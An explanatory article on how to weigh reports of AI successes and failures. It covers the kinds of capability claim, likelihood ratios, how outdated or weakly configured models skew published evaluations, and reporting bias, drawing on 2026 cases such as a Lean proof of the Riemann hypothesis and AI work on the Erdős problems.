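# Standards of Evidence for Judging Claims About AI Progress

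## What claims about AI capability say and what would support them

Standards of evidence for claims about progress in artificial intelligence (AI) are rules for deciding how much a report about an AI system, such as one that it solved a problem or made an absurd mistake, should change what people believe about AI in general. Most such reports now concern large language models, which are programs that are trained on very large amounts of text, and often images, and that answer requests in ordinary language. These models improve quickly but unevenly, so people who expect much of AI and people who expect little can both find true examples to cite.

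On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's language model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. A day later, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had confirmed the steps.

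Earlier in the year, people on social media were asking chatbots whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Many chatbots recommended walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put the question to 53 models and found that nearly every major one got it wrong, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

Both reports are true, but readers drew opposite lessons from them. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) describes the proof as the moment when AI overtook humans in perhaps the hardest kind of thinking there is. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* describes sceptics who took the car wash answers as confirmation that AI is not so intelligent after all. The reports do not conflict, because they concern different models and very different tasks,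 and one technology can produce both results. The conflict arises when readers generalise from what happened once to what AI can do.

### Some terms

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems with one another or with people. For example, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 short tasks assembled at Google. In one task the model sees a picture and must count the coffee mugs in the foreground that have no steam rising from them. The tasks are easy for most people, and the researchers chose ones that at least one model had failed.

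A *frontier model* is the most capable model available at a given date. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines the frontier by capability, with no fixed threshold of size or training computation, so the boundary moves. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), a July study of visual puzzles, included GPT-5.5 among its frontier models. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first in the Google ranking, so a claim about "the best models" written in July was out of date.

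*Elicitation* covers the settings, instructions, tools and computing budget that testers use to draw out what a model can do. It can matter as much as the choice of model. Kelly and colleagues ran Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash at several levels of "effort", a setting that controls how much reasoning text the model generates before it answers. On their strictest measure of consistency, it scored 8.0% at minimal effort and 44.7% at high effort. Effort made little difference for some other models. Gemini 4 Neon scored about one percentage point higher at low effort than at the highest setting, which could be chance.

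*Overclaiming* means stating that AI systems can do more than the evidence shows, and *underclaiming* means stating or implying that they can do less. The second term comes from *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021), an essay for natural language processing researchers. Bowman cites a prominent 2018 paper as an example of overclaiming because it announced human parity in machine translation, which he thinks severely overstated the result. Someone who said at the end of 2026 that language models cannot contribute anything to research mathematics would be underclaiming. Bowman also notes that researchers usually overclaim about their own methods and underclaim about existing ones.

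### Four kinds of claim

An **existence claim** is the claim that some AI system has done a task at least once under stated conditions. One verified success proves it, and failures on other attempts, however many, don't disprove it. A critic can refute it only by showing that the success did not happen as described, for example because the checking was faulty, the answer was in the training data, or a person did the part that mattered.

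A claim about AI capability should state the conditions under which the result was achieved. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the proof amazing but objects to the many posts that credited it to AI alone. Alpöge guided the work for months, and he and Claude relied on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formalised mathematics that people had built up over years. The evidence therefore shows that Claude produced a correct proof with the help of an exceptional mathematician and mathlib, but not that it would have done so for anybody who asked.

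A claim about AI capability also needs to state the task. Alpöge and Claude established that the Riemann hypothesis holds. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof must give human beings insight, and that this one gives none. They have a point about the text, since Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran past 250,000 pages and that Alpöge himself called it unreadable. But their objection applies only if the task was to explain to mathematicians why the hypothesis holds.

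A **reliability claim** is the claim that a system succeeds at a stated rate on a defined set of tasks. Supporting one requires many trials drawn fairly from that set, with the failures counted. A single failure refutes the claim that a system always succeeds, but it does not refute the claim that the system can succeed, and it is only very weak evidence against the claim that it succeeds 95% of the time.

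Kelly and colleagues designed their benchmark to distinguish whether a model can do a task from whether it does it every time. They gave each task to each model six times. Suppose a model answers correctly in five of the six runs. Its single-try accuracy is 5/6, or 83%. If we draw four of the six runs at random, the chance that at least one is correct is 100%, because only one run was wrong. The chance that all four are correct is 33%, because only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four leave out the wrong run. The six answers therefore fully support the claim that the model can do the task, but barely support the claim that it does it every time.

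The researchers then grouped their tasks into 136 families of four close variants and applied both standards to 16 runs per family. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% for getting at least one run right and 92.4% for getting all 16 right. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small and fast model, scored 98.8% and 18.6%. The two models would seem about equally good if judged only on getting at least one run right.

Reports of success often come without the information needed to support a reliability claim. When OpenAI released a large batch of new mathematical results in October 2026, Marcus complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026) that the company had disclosed nothing about the failure rate. Each correct proof establishes an existence claim, but the proofs together don't establish a success rate, because nobody outside the company knows how many problems the model tried.

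In June, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) described a contrasting case, a test in which the best model solved six or seven of ten research-level problems. That is a rate on a defined set, but an imprecise one. If the ten problems were a random sample of such problems, six successes would fit a long-run rate anywhere from about 31% to 83%. The school grade in the headline also makes the result sound mediocre, although it includes at least six existence claims about research mathematics, one for each problem solved.

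A **limit claim** is the claim that current systems, or all systems of a kind, cannot do a task. It denies an existence claim, so one verified success by a system within its scope refutes it. Supporting a limit claim is much harder. The strongest systems must fail repeatedly, under good elicitation, when testers are trying to get them to succeed. An explanation of why the systems fail also helps, and a claim about all systems of a kind requires one, because nobody can test systems that do not exist yet.

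The July study of visual puzzles tested six frontier models on 17 tasks with five items each, such as counting the loops in a tangle. GPT-5.5 came first with 9 of 85 items correct, and scored zero on 11 of the 17 tasks. Three people averaged 96.1%. These scores are good evidence that the models were bad at the puzzles, but weaker evidence that they could not do them. A model with a one-in-five chance of solving each item would still miss all five items in a task about a third of the time. On one counting task where GPT-5.5 scored zero, three Claude models each got one item right, although a single correct count may be a lucky guess.

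Claims that AI can't do something often don't last. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), wrote in its opening note that OpenAI's o3 model had made a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that many experts, including him, had until recently thought was out of reach. The SimpleBench team presented its set of more than 200 everyday reasoning and trick questions as a test on which human reasoning still surpassed that of frontier models. Its nine human participants averaged 83.7%, just ahead of Claude Fable at 81.9%. The team has since struck through the words "still surpasses". Marcus also made a claim of this kind when he remarked that current AI could not have proved the Riemann hypothesis on its own. Alpöge's success neither supports nor refutes that claim, because Alpöge was involved throughout, but an unaided proof by current AI would refute it.

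A **trend claim** is the claim that capability is rising quickly, slowly or not at all. Establishing one requires measurements from several dates, on the same test and under comparable elicitation. On Kelly and colleagues' strict measure, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.7% and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 73.7%, both at maximum effort. This is evidence against the claim that Anthropic's models have stopped improving at easy tasks, but two results from one company are weak evidence for a general rate of progress.

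Lists of achievements are harder to use. De Toffoli and Duede recount that in 2026 AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős in May, OpenAI released a proof of the Navier–Stokes problem in September and hundreds of further solutions in October, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The acceleration is hard to deny, but the list isn't drawn from a fixed set of problems, so it can't be used to measure the rate of progress. It can still show that a forecast was wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, as saying that one week before the proof arrived, forecasters still expected it in 2035. If so, AI was advancing faster in mathematics than those forecasters expected.

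### Evidence as a likelihood ratio

Proof and refutation are the extreme cases. Most reports only make a claim somewhat more or less credible, and the *likelihood ratio* measures by how much:

likelihood ratio = (probability of the report if the claim is true) ÷ (probability of the report if the claim is false)

A likelihood ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 means the report is no evidence either way, however striking it is. The odds that the claim is true after the report equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio.

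In the Google study, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of the tasks correctly on a single try, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered 68.7%. Suppose a website runs on one of these two models, and a visitor who thinks each equally likely wants to test the claim that it runs on Astra. The visitor decides beforehand to count the result whatever it is, then picks one of the 544 tasks at random and gives it to the site once.

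- If the answer is right, the ratio is 97.8 ÷ 68.7, or about 1.4. The probability of Astra rises from 50% to 59%.
- If the answer is wrong, the ratio is 2.2 ÷ 31.3, or about 0.07. The probability of Astra falls from 50% to about 7%.

One failure changes the visitor's estimate far more than one success, and it would take eight successes on other randomly chosen tasks to outweigh it. The failure is more informative here because the tasks are easy enough that even the weaker model usually gets them right. On a task that weak models almost never solve, a success would be more informative. The calculation also assumes that the visitor would report the trial whatever its outcome, because selective reporting changes both probabilities.

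The same reasoning shows where people disagree about the Riemann proof. For the claim that Claude and Alpöge proved the hypothesis, the ratio is enormous, because a false proof would hardly pass several independent checkers. For the claim that AI is becoming equally powerful in medicine or business, the ratio depends on how probable such a proof would be if the ability did *not* carry over to those fields. Marcus thinks it would be quite probable, which would put the ratio close to 1, because mathematics has Lean and mathlib, which let a system check at once whether a step is valid, and most fields have nothing similar. Yudkowsky expects the methods to carry over to anything that people can definitely test, including the improvement of AI itself. Both think checkable answers were important, but they disagree about how much of the world's work has them, and another theorem would do little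 to settle that.

### What the two errors cost

Bowman's essay describes the harms of both overclaiming and underclaiming. Overclaiming encourages people to deploy systems recklessly in high-stakes settings, where a model that usually works can still do serious harm. It also damages a research field's credibility when systems fall short of the claims.

Bowman argues that underclaiming backfires when researchers stress a system's limitations in the hope of discouraging harmful uses. A company that uses a model to screen job applications can see that the model is useful. If critics tell its managers that the model understands nothing, the managers have a reason to stop listening, and they will be slow to believe the same critics' accurate reports that the model discriminates against some applicants. Underclaiming also leaves people unprepared. Governments and researchers need time to plan for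 the effects of more capable systems, and they are unlikely to start while the experts they consult play down the progress already made.

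## Which system was tested and how widely the conclusion applies

A report that "AI" solved or failed a task comes from a test of particular systems on a particular occasion. Before weighing it, a reader should find out:

- which model the testers used, down to the version
- when the company released that model
- when the testers ran the test
- which settings, instructions and tools they used
- whether the conclusion concerns that model or "AI" in general.

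A model's release date and test date matter as well as the paper's publication date, because a model can be the best available when researchers test it and well behind newer models by the time their paper comes out.

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) describes a composite case that shows what happens when these details are left out. Researchers test GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, on written descriptions of patients. They give it no tools, web search or reasoning mode, a setting in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. They write in their abstract that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A few days later a headline says that AI fails at clinical diagnosis, and a doctor who reads both concludes that language models can't diagnose patients. Nobody in this chain made anything up, but the doctor now believes a limit claim about all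 language models, when the test supports at most a limit claim about one small model under poor conditions.

### Old failures and new models

Bowman's essay on underclaiming, published in its final form in May 2022, is the first full account of this problem. His most striking case begins with a 2017 study by Robin Jia and Percy Liang. They wrote a simple algorithm that added misleading text to the paragraphs in SQuAD, a benchmark in which a system reads a paragraph and answers questions about it. The added text caused many of the best systems of the time to answer incorrectly but did not fool people.

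The study was sound, and it lowered expectations that were too high. But researchers kept citing it after the technology had changed. From 2018, developers increasingly used *pretraining*, training a model on a large body of general text before adapting it to a task. Bowman collected two pretrained models' scores on Jia and Liang's questions and compared them with the score of the best SQuAD system in the 2017 study. The scores measure how much a system's answers overlap with the correct ones, and 100 is perfect.

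| Questions | ReasoNet (2017) | BERT-Base (2018) | XLNet-Base (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 81 | 87 | 89 |
| First altered set | 39 | 64 | 69 |
| Second altered set | 50 | 72 | 77 |

On the first altered set, the shortfall from a perfect score fell from 61 points to 31 in two years. The weakness had shrunk but not disappeared: XLNet still lost 20 points when the misleading text was present, compared with 42 for ReasoNet. In 2020 the linguist Tal Linzen nevertheless cited the 2017 result to support a claim about "current deep learning systems" in an award-winning paper. Other widely cited papers did much the same.

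Bowman found a milder form of the problem in research that analyses how models fail. He randomly sampled ten papers on pretrained models from the analysis track of NAACL 2021, a leading conference on language technology. None examined a model released after the summer of 2019, and five examined only BERT, released in the autumn of 2018. The median lag between a model's release and the analysis was nearly three years. When he repeated the exercise on another conference later that year, the median was two years.

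Ten papers are a small sample, but a lag of that length could easily change the results. On one set of commonsense questions, BERT scored slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a newer model, scored 96%. DeBERTa is so similar to BERT in design that researchers could usually have run the same analysis on it without changing their methods. Bowman acknowledges that careful analysis takes time and that researchers often keep using an older model to reproduce effects that others have seen. But he is concerned that reviews of the literature set the successes of the newest systems beside the weaknesses of systems from several years earlier, and that the weaknesses may look so severe that readers find the successes hard to believe.

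Researchers can also apply a conclusion too widely when it rests on an argument instead of a test. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language, meaning text with no link to anything outside it, cannot in principle learn meaning. Bowman finds this convincing if "meaning" refers to how language relates to the world. But the argument doesn't imply anything about how well such a system will translate a document or answer a question, and it does not straightforwardly apply to models that also learn from images, as many now do. Bowman quotes later papers that cite it as though Bender and Koller had measured the performance of particular models. One group uses it to motivate a change in how they train a language model, but their model would still learn from text alone, so if Bender and Koller are right, the change could not help it learn meaning.

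Bowman attributes much of this to well-meant resistance to hype. A competing explanation is that academics have ordinary reasons to make existing systems look bad. Someone who proposes a new method needs a problem for it to solve, and benefits if older methods seem weak. Researchers also copy citations from earlier papers without checking them. These habits are common even in fields without hype. They fit the last example better than Bowman's explanation does, because people who want to dampen enthusiasm for language models would be unlikely to announce a better one. They fit the ten conference papers less well, because people who only analyse a model have no rival model to promote.

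The motive matters little to someone reading a single claim, because an outdated citation misleads either way, but it does affect which papers deserve extra suspicion. If researchers chose old models mainly to show that AI is overrated, the papers with the most negative conclusions should have tested the weakest models. Gringras and Salahshoor later tested that prediction on thousands of papers.

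### How old the tested models are

Bowman's evidence came from a handful of papers. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, has since measured the lag across 1,845 publications from 2023 to 2026 that compared language models with one another or with some standard. For each publication, she counted the days from the release of the newest model tested to the publication date. The median lag was 246 days in 2023, 557 in 2025 and 531 in 2026.

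By 2026, 97% of the publications for which Gabashvili could identify a successor to the tested model came out after that successor. This figure measures how fast companies release models more than how wrong the papers are. A successor may be no better at the task tested, and she does not treat its existence as refuting a paper's findings.

Slow peer review explains only part of the delay. Among journal articles that were published after a successor model and for which Gabashvili had usable dates, 80.6% were already out of date in this sense when the journal received them. The median age of the model at submission was 299 days, and the median time from submission to publication was 137 days. Some of these papers may have been submitted to other journals first, in which case peer review accounts for more of the delay than these figures show. Researchers post preprints without waiting for review,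 and the models tested in them were newer, but their median age was still 218 days.

Medicine shows the same pattern. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, mapped 11,628 records from PubMed, the main index of medical research. The average time between the release of the newest model named and the study's publication grew from about four months in early 2023 to about eighteen months in mid-2026, in the 5,775 records where they could calculate it.

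Some of that growth is automatic. If a company stops updating a model and researchers keep studying it, the model gets three months older every quarter. Bin Tareaf and colleagues therefore estimated that the average lag would have reached nearly 33 months if researchers had kept to the mix of models they used in 2023. Researchers were moving to newer models, but at only a little more than half the speed needed to stop the lag from growing.

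The study also found that the most rigorous designs tested some of the oldest models. The median randomised trial evaluated a model that was 21 months old, compared with 3 months for the median preprint. Bin Tareaf and colleagues think this gap is due to the choice of model rather than the time that trials take. Among studies of model families that companies were still developing, trials were no further behind than other designs. However, 62% of trials tested a discontinued family, compared with 16% of preprints.

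That comparison can't fully separate the two causes, because only 22 trials tested a family still in development, and a slow trial that begins with a current model may end with a discontinued one. Whatever the cause, a reader who trusts only randomised trials, a sensible rule in most of medicine, will get an especially outdated view of what language models can do. It may also be hard to tell how outdated that view is, because half of the trials that named a model family did not specify the version.

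### The Frontier Lag audit

Age is a crude measure of how far behind a model is. For example, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet on the same day, but Opus was clearly stronger. Gringras and Salahshoor measured the lag in capability instead, and they preregistered their hypotheses and methods.

Gringras and Salahshoor started with 112,303 records from OpenAlex, a database of scholarly works, covering January 2022 to April 2026. They used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts, and selected 18,574 papers that tested a named language model on a practical task in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education. They then scored the strongest model in each paper on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines results from many benchmarks, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 on it. A paper's gap is the score of the best model available on the test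 date minus the score of the strongest model in the paper.

The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which a gap could be calculated. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. About 17% of the papers had no gap because they tested the best model then available.

The size of the gap depends heavily on when the researchers ran their tests. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could analyse gave a test date, so for most of the others they assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raised the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a full year lowered it to 3.83.

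Among the 746 papers that disclosed a test date and had a scored model, the median gap was 3.52 points, about a third of the headline figure. This may be because researchers who record their test dates take more care to use good models. Or tests may usually happen earlier than the audit assumes, in which case the headline figure compares the tested models with ones that did not exist yet. The audit can't distinguish between these explanations. It is strong evidence that the typical paper tests a model behind the frontier, but weak evidence of the size of the gap.

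The finding that the gap is growing is more secure. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that it widened by 4.07 points a year, and by at least 1.83 under every assumption they tried about test dates. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year over roughly the same period, so the tested models were improving too, at about two-thirds of the frontier's pace. Bin Tareaf and colleagues describe much the same pattern in medicine.

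Vague model names add to the uncertainty. In 810 of the 8,775 papers from 2025, the audit classed the strongest model as GPT-3.5 or older, but only 174 of those papers named GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Most of the others referred to "ChatGPT", which the audit treated as GPT-3.5 even though the product has run on many models. When Gringras and Salahshoor instead guessed the model from the date and from mentions of a paid subscription, the overall median gap fell to 9.01 points.

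They also looked for papers that tested a model when the same company already offered a stronger one released within 90 days of it. They found 4,014, with a median difference of 12.63 points between the two models. That median depends heavily on one pair, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which 2,588 of the papers involved. The audit's data put their release dates exactly 90 days apart, but OpenAI dates GPT-4 one day earlier, which puts the pair outside the limit. With that correction, the median falls to 8.54.

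### From one model to "AI"

Testing an old or weak model does little harm if readers know that the result concerns that model. But Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about AI or language models in general. The estimate involves some judgement about wording. Two people labelled a sample of the papers by hand, and the estimate would be 50.2% using one person's labels and 58.6% using the other's. The odds that an abstract generalises this way rose by about 23% with each year of publication.

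Researchers have some basis for a general conclusion about language models if they test ten of the best models from several companies and find the same weakness in all of them, but not if they test only one cheap model. The audit counts general conclusions the same way in both cases, so it shows how common they are but not how many go beyond the evidence.

Readers often can't check for themselves because papers leave out the settings. Among papers that tested a model with a reasoning mode, 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts disclosed whether it was on. Of 3,052 full texts, 36 (1.2%) gave all the settings that applied to the model. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a reporting checklist, VERSIO-AI, to fill these gaps.

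They also counted the papers that had three problems at once: the model was at least 12 points behind the frontier, the settings were weak or undisclosed, and the abstract drew a general conclusion without a human comparison. In fields where one would expect a human comparison, 8.9% of papers had all three. The figure rises to 36.8% if either a general conclusion or a missing comparison is enough to meet the third condition. The case of the doctor and the headline is therefore realistic, but whether it is typical depends on how strictly one defines it.

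#### Do negative papers test weaker models?

Gringras and Salahshoor found no evidence, across 12,660 papers, that those with negative conclusions about AI tested models further from the frontier than those with positive conclusions. After adjusting for field, year and journal, the negative papers tested models 0.29 points closer to the frontier, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference in the gap runs from -0.79 to 0.20, which includes zero. The result did not support their registered prediction that negative papers would test models further from the frontier. People who think that critics understate AI often make a similar claim, accusing them of testing old models.

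This interval is narrow, so the null result doesn't just mean that the study was too small to detect a difference. The interval is consistent with negative papers being about 0.2 points further behind the frontier, which is trivial next to a median gap of 10.45, or even 3.52. In a simpler analysis that did not adjust for the journal, negative papers were 0.77 points closer to the frontier.

The result has weaknesses. A language model sorted the conclusions into positive, negative, mixed and neutral, and it agreed with the human labels slightly less often than the plan required. Random labelling mistakes would tend to hide a real difference, although they are unlikely to hide a large one completely. Gringras and Salahshoor also left out a planned adjustment for the type of institution where the researchers worked, which could affect whether they can afford the best models. The test covers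 only the choice of model. Researchers who reached negative conclusions might still have used worse prompts or fewer tools, and too few papers disclose their settings for anyone to check.

Even so, the result counts against the idea that researchers pick weak models to make AI look bad. Cost and habit are more likely reasons, and they affect AI enthusiasts too. Gringras and Salahshoor note that a frontier model at a high reasoning setting can cost 10 to 100 times as much per unit of text as a smaller model from the same company, though they don't estimate how much of the lag this explains. A reader who discounts a negative paper because its model is old should also check the age of the models in positive papers.

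The same lag affects reported successes and failures differently, however. If a 2023 model succeeded at a task, it is still true that some AI system can do it, and newer models probably can too. If the model failed, the result may no longer hold for any system people use now. A literature whose successes and failures are equally out of date will therefore tend to make current AI look weaker than it is, even if nobody intends it.

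#### Distance from the frontier and distance from the truth

Gringras and Salahshoor warn that how far a tested model lags behind the frontier does not show how wrong a study's conclusion is. They did not rerun any of the experiments, so they don't know how many of the conclusions would change with a better model. Some would probably stand. For example, new frontier models failed most of the visual puzzles in the July study described earlier, so testing older models would have led to much the same conclusion.

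Suppose an old, weak model fails at a legal task, and someone claims that today's best model would fail too. The old model would very probably have failed if the claim is true, but it might easily have failed even if the claim is false. The likelihood ratio is therefore not far above 1, and the old failure is only weak evidence for the claim. It is not evidence that today's best model would succeed either, and claiming that would require testing the model on the task.

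### How settings change a score

Gringras and Salahshoor use a worked example to show how much the choice of model and settings might matter. They start with the 80.8% score Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.6, at a high reasoning setting, on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real problems in software projects. They then apply nine downgrades of a kind common in published research, and the score falls to 9.9%.

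The first four steps account for most of the fall. The table gives the change each step is supposed to represent and what happened to the model. The *scaffold* is the software around a model that lets it read files, run code and try again.

| Intended change | Score before | Score after | Change of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mode off | 80.8% | 72.5% | Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Opus 4 |
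| Cheaper model in the family | 72.5% | 63.7% | Claude Opus 4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Weaker scaffold | 63.7% | 33.6% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| No tools | 33.6% | 23.2% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o |

The other five steps are an older version of the model, a different company's model, a plainer prompt, one default answer instead of several attempts, and a smaller computing budget. Together they multiply the score by about 0.43, from 23.2% to 9.9%.

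Gringras and Salahshoor present this only as an illustration, because every step in the table changes the model as well as the setting, so nobody can tell how much of each drop comes from the setting. The largest step, for example, changes the scaffold. In their notes, they also cite scores of 33.4% and 49.0% for an earlier and a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the 33.6% in the table came from the earlier version, the weaker scaffold may have made almost no difference, and the drop would come from the older model. The tools step is even weaker evidence, because it compares two models in the same scaffold and doesn't measure what happens when testers take the tools away.

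Only the first three steps are based on scores that Gringras and Salahshoor treat as direct measurements. They estimated the other six from the nearest published results, some of which come from other kinds of test. For example, the factor for a plainer prompt is based on research about mathematics and reasoning problems. The starting score may also be too high. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the benchmark is increasingly contaminated, meaning that its problems or solutions are in training data.

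Multiplying the factors together also assumes that each downgrade lowers the score by the same proportion regardless of the others. Gringras and Salahshoor point out that this is often false, because a model that reasons for longer can partly make up for a poor scaffold. Even so, a test set-up can remove most of a model's score even when each choice looks reasonable. If nine independent handicaps each leave 95% of the score, 63% remains, and if each leaves 90%, only 39% remains.

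Experiments that keep the model fixed and change one setting, as the Google study did with reasoning effort, are much better evidence. One paper that Gringras and Salahshoor praise for good reporting, a 2025 study of competitive programming, lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice in the same table, once with reasoning and once without, so readers can see the difference.

Extra help does not always improve a model's score. Medprompt, an elaborate prompting method, raised GPT-4's scores on medical questions in 2023, but when researchers tried it the following year on o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, it made the results worse. So a reader who learns that a model was tested with a plain prompt can't assume that its score was too low, let alone work out by how much.

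## How many attempts lie behind a reported success or failure

A report can give the exact model and settings and still mislead, because people seldom mention how many attempts they made before the one they describe. The *denominator* of a reported success or failure is the number of attempts it was drawn from. *Reporting bias* is the tendency to publish or share some outcomes more often than others, and it usually leaves readers not knowing the denominator.

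### The arithmetic of a selected report

Suppose a company runs its help service on one of two systems. One answers 98% of customers' questions correctly and the other answers 50%. A customer who thinks the two equally likely asks one random question and gets a wrong answer. The weaker system gets 50% of questions wrong and the stronger one 2%, so the likelihood ratio is 25 to 1 in favour of the weaker system. The customer should now be about 96% sure that the company uses the weaker system.

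Now suppose the customer asks 100 questions and posts one wrong answer online without mentioning the other 99. The weaker system almost certainly gets at least one question wrong. The stronger system gets all 100 right with probability 0.98^100, or about 0.13, so it gets at least one wrong with probability of about 0.87. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1 ÷ 0.87, or about 1.15. A reader who knows how the customer found the wrong answer should therefore raise the probability that the system is the weaker one from 50% to only about 54%, even though the answer is real and looks the same as the one in the first case.

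| Attempts | Chance that the 98% system fails at least once | Ratio in favour of the 50% system, given one reported failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 25 to 1 |
| 10 | 18% | 5.5 to 1 |
| 100 | 87% | 1.15 to 1 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 1 to 1 |

Selected successes lose their value as evidence at the same rate. One success on a randomly chosen problem favours a system that solves 50% of such problems over one that solves 2%, again by 25 to 1. If somebody tries 100 problems and announces only one solution, the ratio falls to 1.15, because even the 2% system would have an 87% chance of solving at least one.

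Knowing the total number of attempts can reverse the conclusion. If the customer adds that the other 99 answers were right, the report is strong evidence for the better system, because a system that is right half the time would almost never get 99 out of 100.

Reports can be selective even when nobody hides anything. If 100 customers ask one question each and only those who get a wrong answer post about it, each poster has honestly reported everything they saw, but the public sees only the failures from 100 attempts. A reader therefore has to consider how many people tried, as well as how often each person tried.

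### The Erdős problems

The best-documented case of reporting bias in AI concerns the more than one thousand problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, launched a website in 2023 that collects the problems and marks each one as open or solved. "Open" means only that Bloom does not know of a paper that solves the problem.

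In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, noticed that an open problem on the site looked too easy. He gave it to ChatGPT, which found a published solution. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that he and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find old solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

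Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, described them in his own post as "previously unsolved". Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation", since GPT-5 had only found papers that Bloom had not known about. Weil deleted the post and, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend only to be smacked down*, said he had misunderstood Sellke.

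So the existence claim was false as Weil stated it, but GPT-5 had found solutions in the literature that specialists had missed. In *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*, Nusca (2025) quotes Bloom as calling its ability to search the literature "already useful and impressive enough".

An OpenAI executive could misread a colleague's post whether or not the company's models were close to proving new theorems, so the mistake is very weak evidence about OpenAI's progress, with a likelihood ratio near 1. *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025) nevertheless presented it as the latest sign that the company's path to super-intelligent machines was looking "ever fuzzier". Seven months later, an OpenAI model disproved one of Erdős's best-known conjectures.

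Old solutions to Erdős problems kept turning up in the meantime. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how Kevin Barreto, now a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price believed they had the first fully autonomous AI solution of an Erdős problem that no human had solved. A few hours after Barreto posted it on Christmas morning, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. By 4 January 2026 the pair had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve a different problem, number 728, and nobody could find an earlier solution.

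Even a new solution can seem more impressive than it is if readers don't know how many people had tried before. The mathematician Terence Tao keeps a public list of AI contributions to the Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reports his warning that many of the easier problems have never had serious attention. A problem may have stayed open for 50 years because hundreds of mathematicians failed to solve it or because nobody seriously tried.

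#### Counting the failures

In a social media post on 17 January, Tao (2026) pointed out that people and companies have little reason to report that an AI tool got nowhere on an open problem, and that such reports are less likely to spread than news of a success. He recommended a new database in which Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven were recording both successful and failed attempts. From that database, he estimated the true success rate on the Erdős problems at "a percentage point or two", with the successes concentrated among the easiest problems.

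Tools that solve 1% to 2% of more than 600 open problems will produce roughly 6 to 12 solutions. Those solutions could lead to a long series of true announcements, even though the tools fail around 98% of the time.

The database, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, is not a controlled experiment. Most of the early attempts used GPT-5.2 Pro. Volunteers can submit attempts, so the database may have some reporting bias of its own. It also carries a warning that "solved" means only that the model claimed a solution. The warning matters because models usually claim one. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician who helped set First Proof, a test of research-level problems, told Scientific American that a model will produce a purported solution 90% of the time.

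*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, gives a fuller count. The team ran an AI system called Aletheia on all 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open in early December 2025. Aletheia's automatic checker screened its answers, and mathematicians graded those that passed.

| Stage | Number | Share of the 700 |
|---|---|---|
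| Problems attempted | 700 | 100% |
| Answers that passed the automatic checker | 212 | 30% |
| Answers that mathematicians found technically correct | 63 | 9% |
| Correct answers to the problem Erdős meant | 13 | 1.9% |
| Apparently new solutions, some of them partial | 5 | 0.7% |

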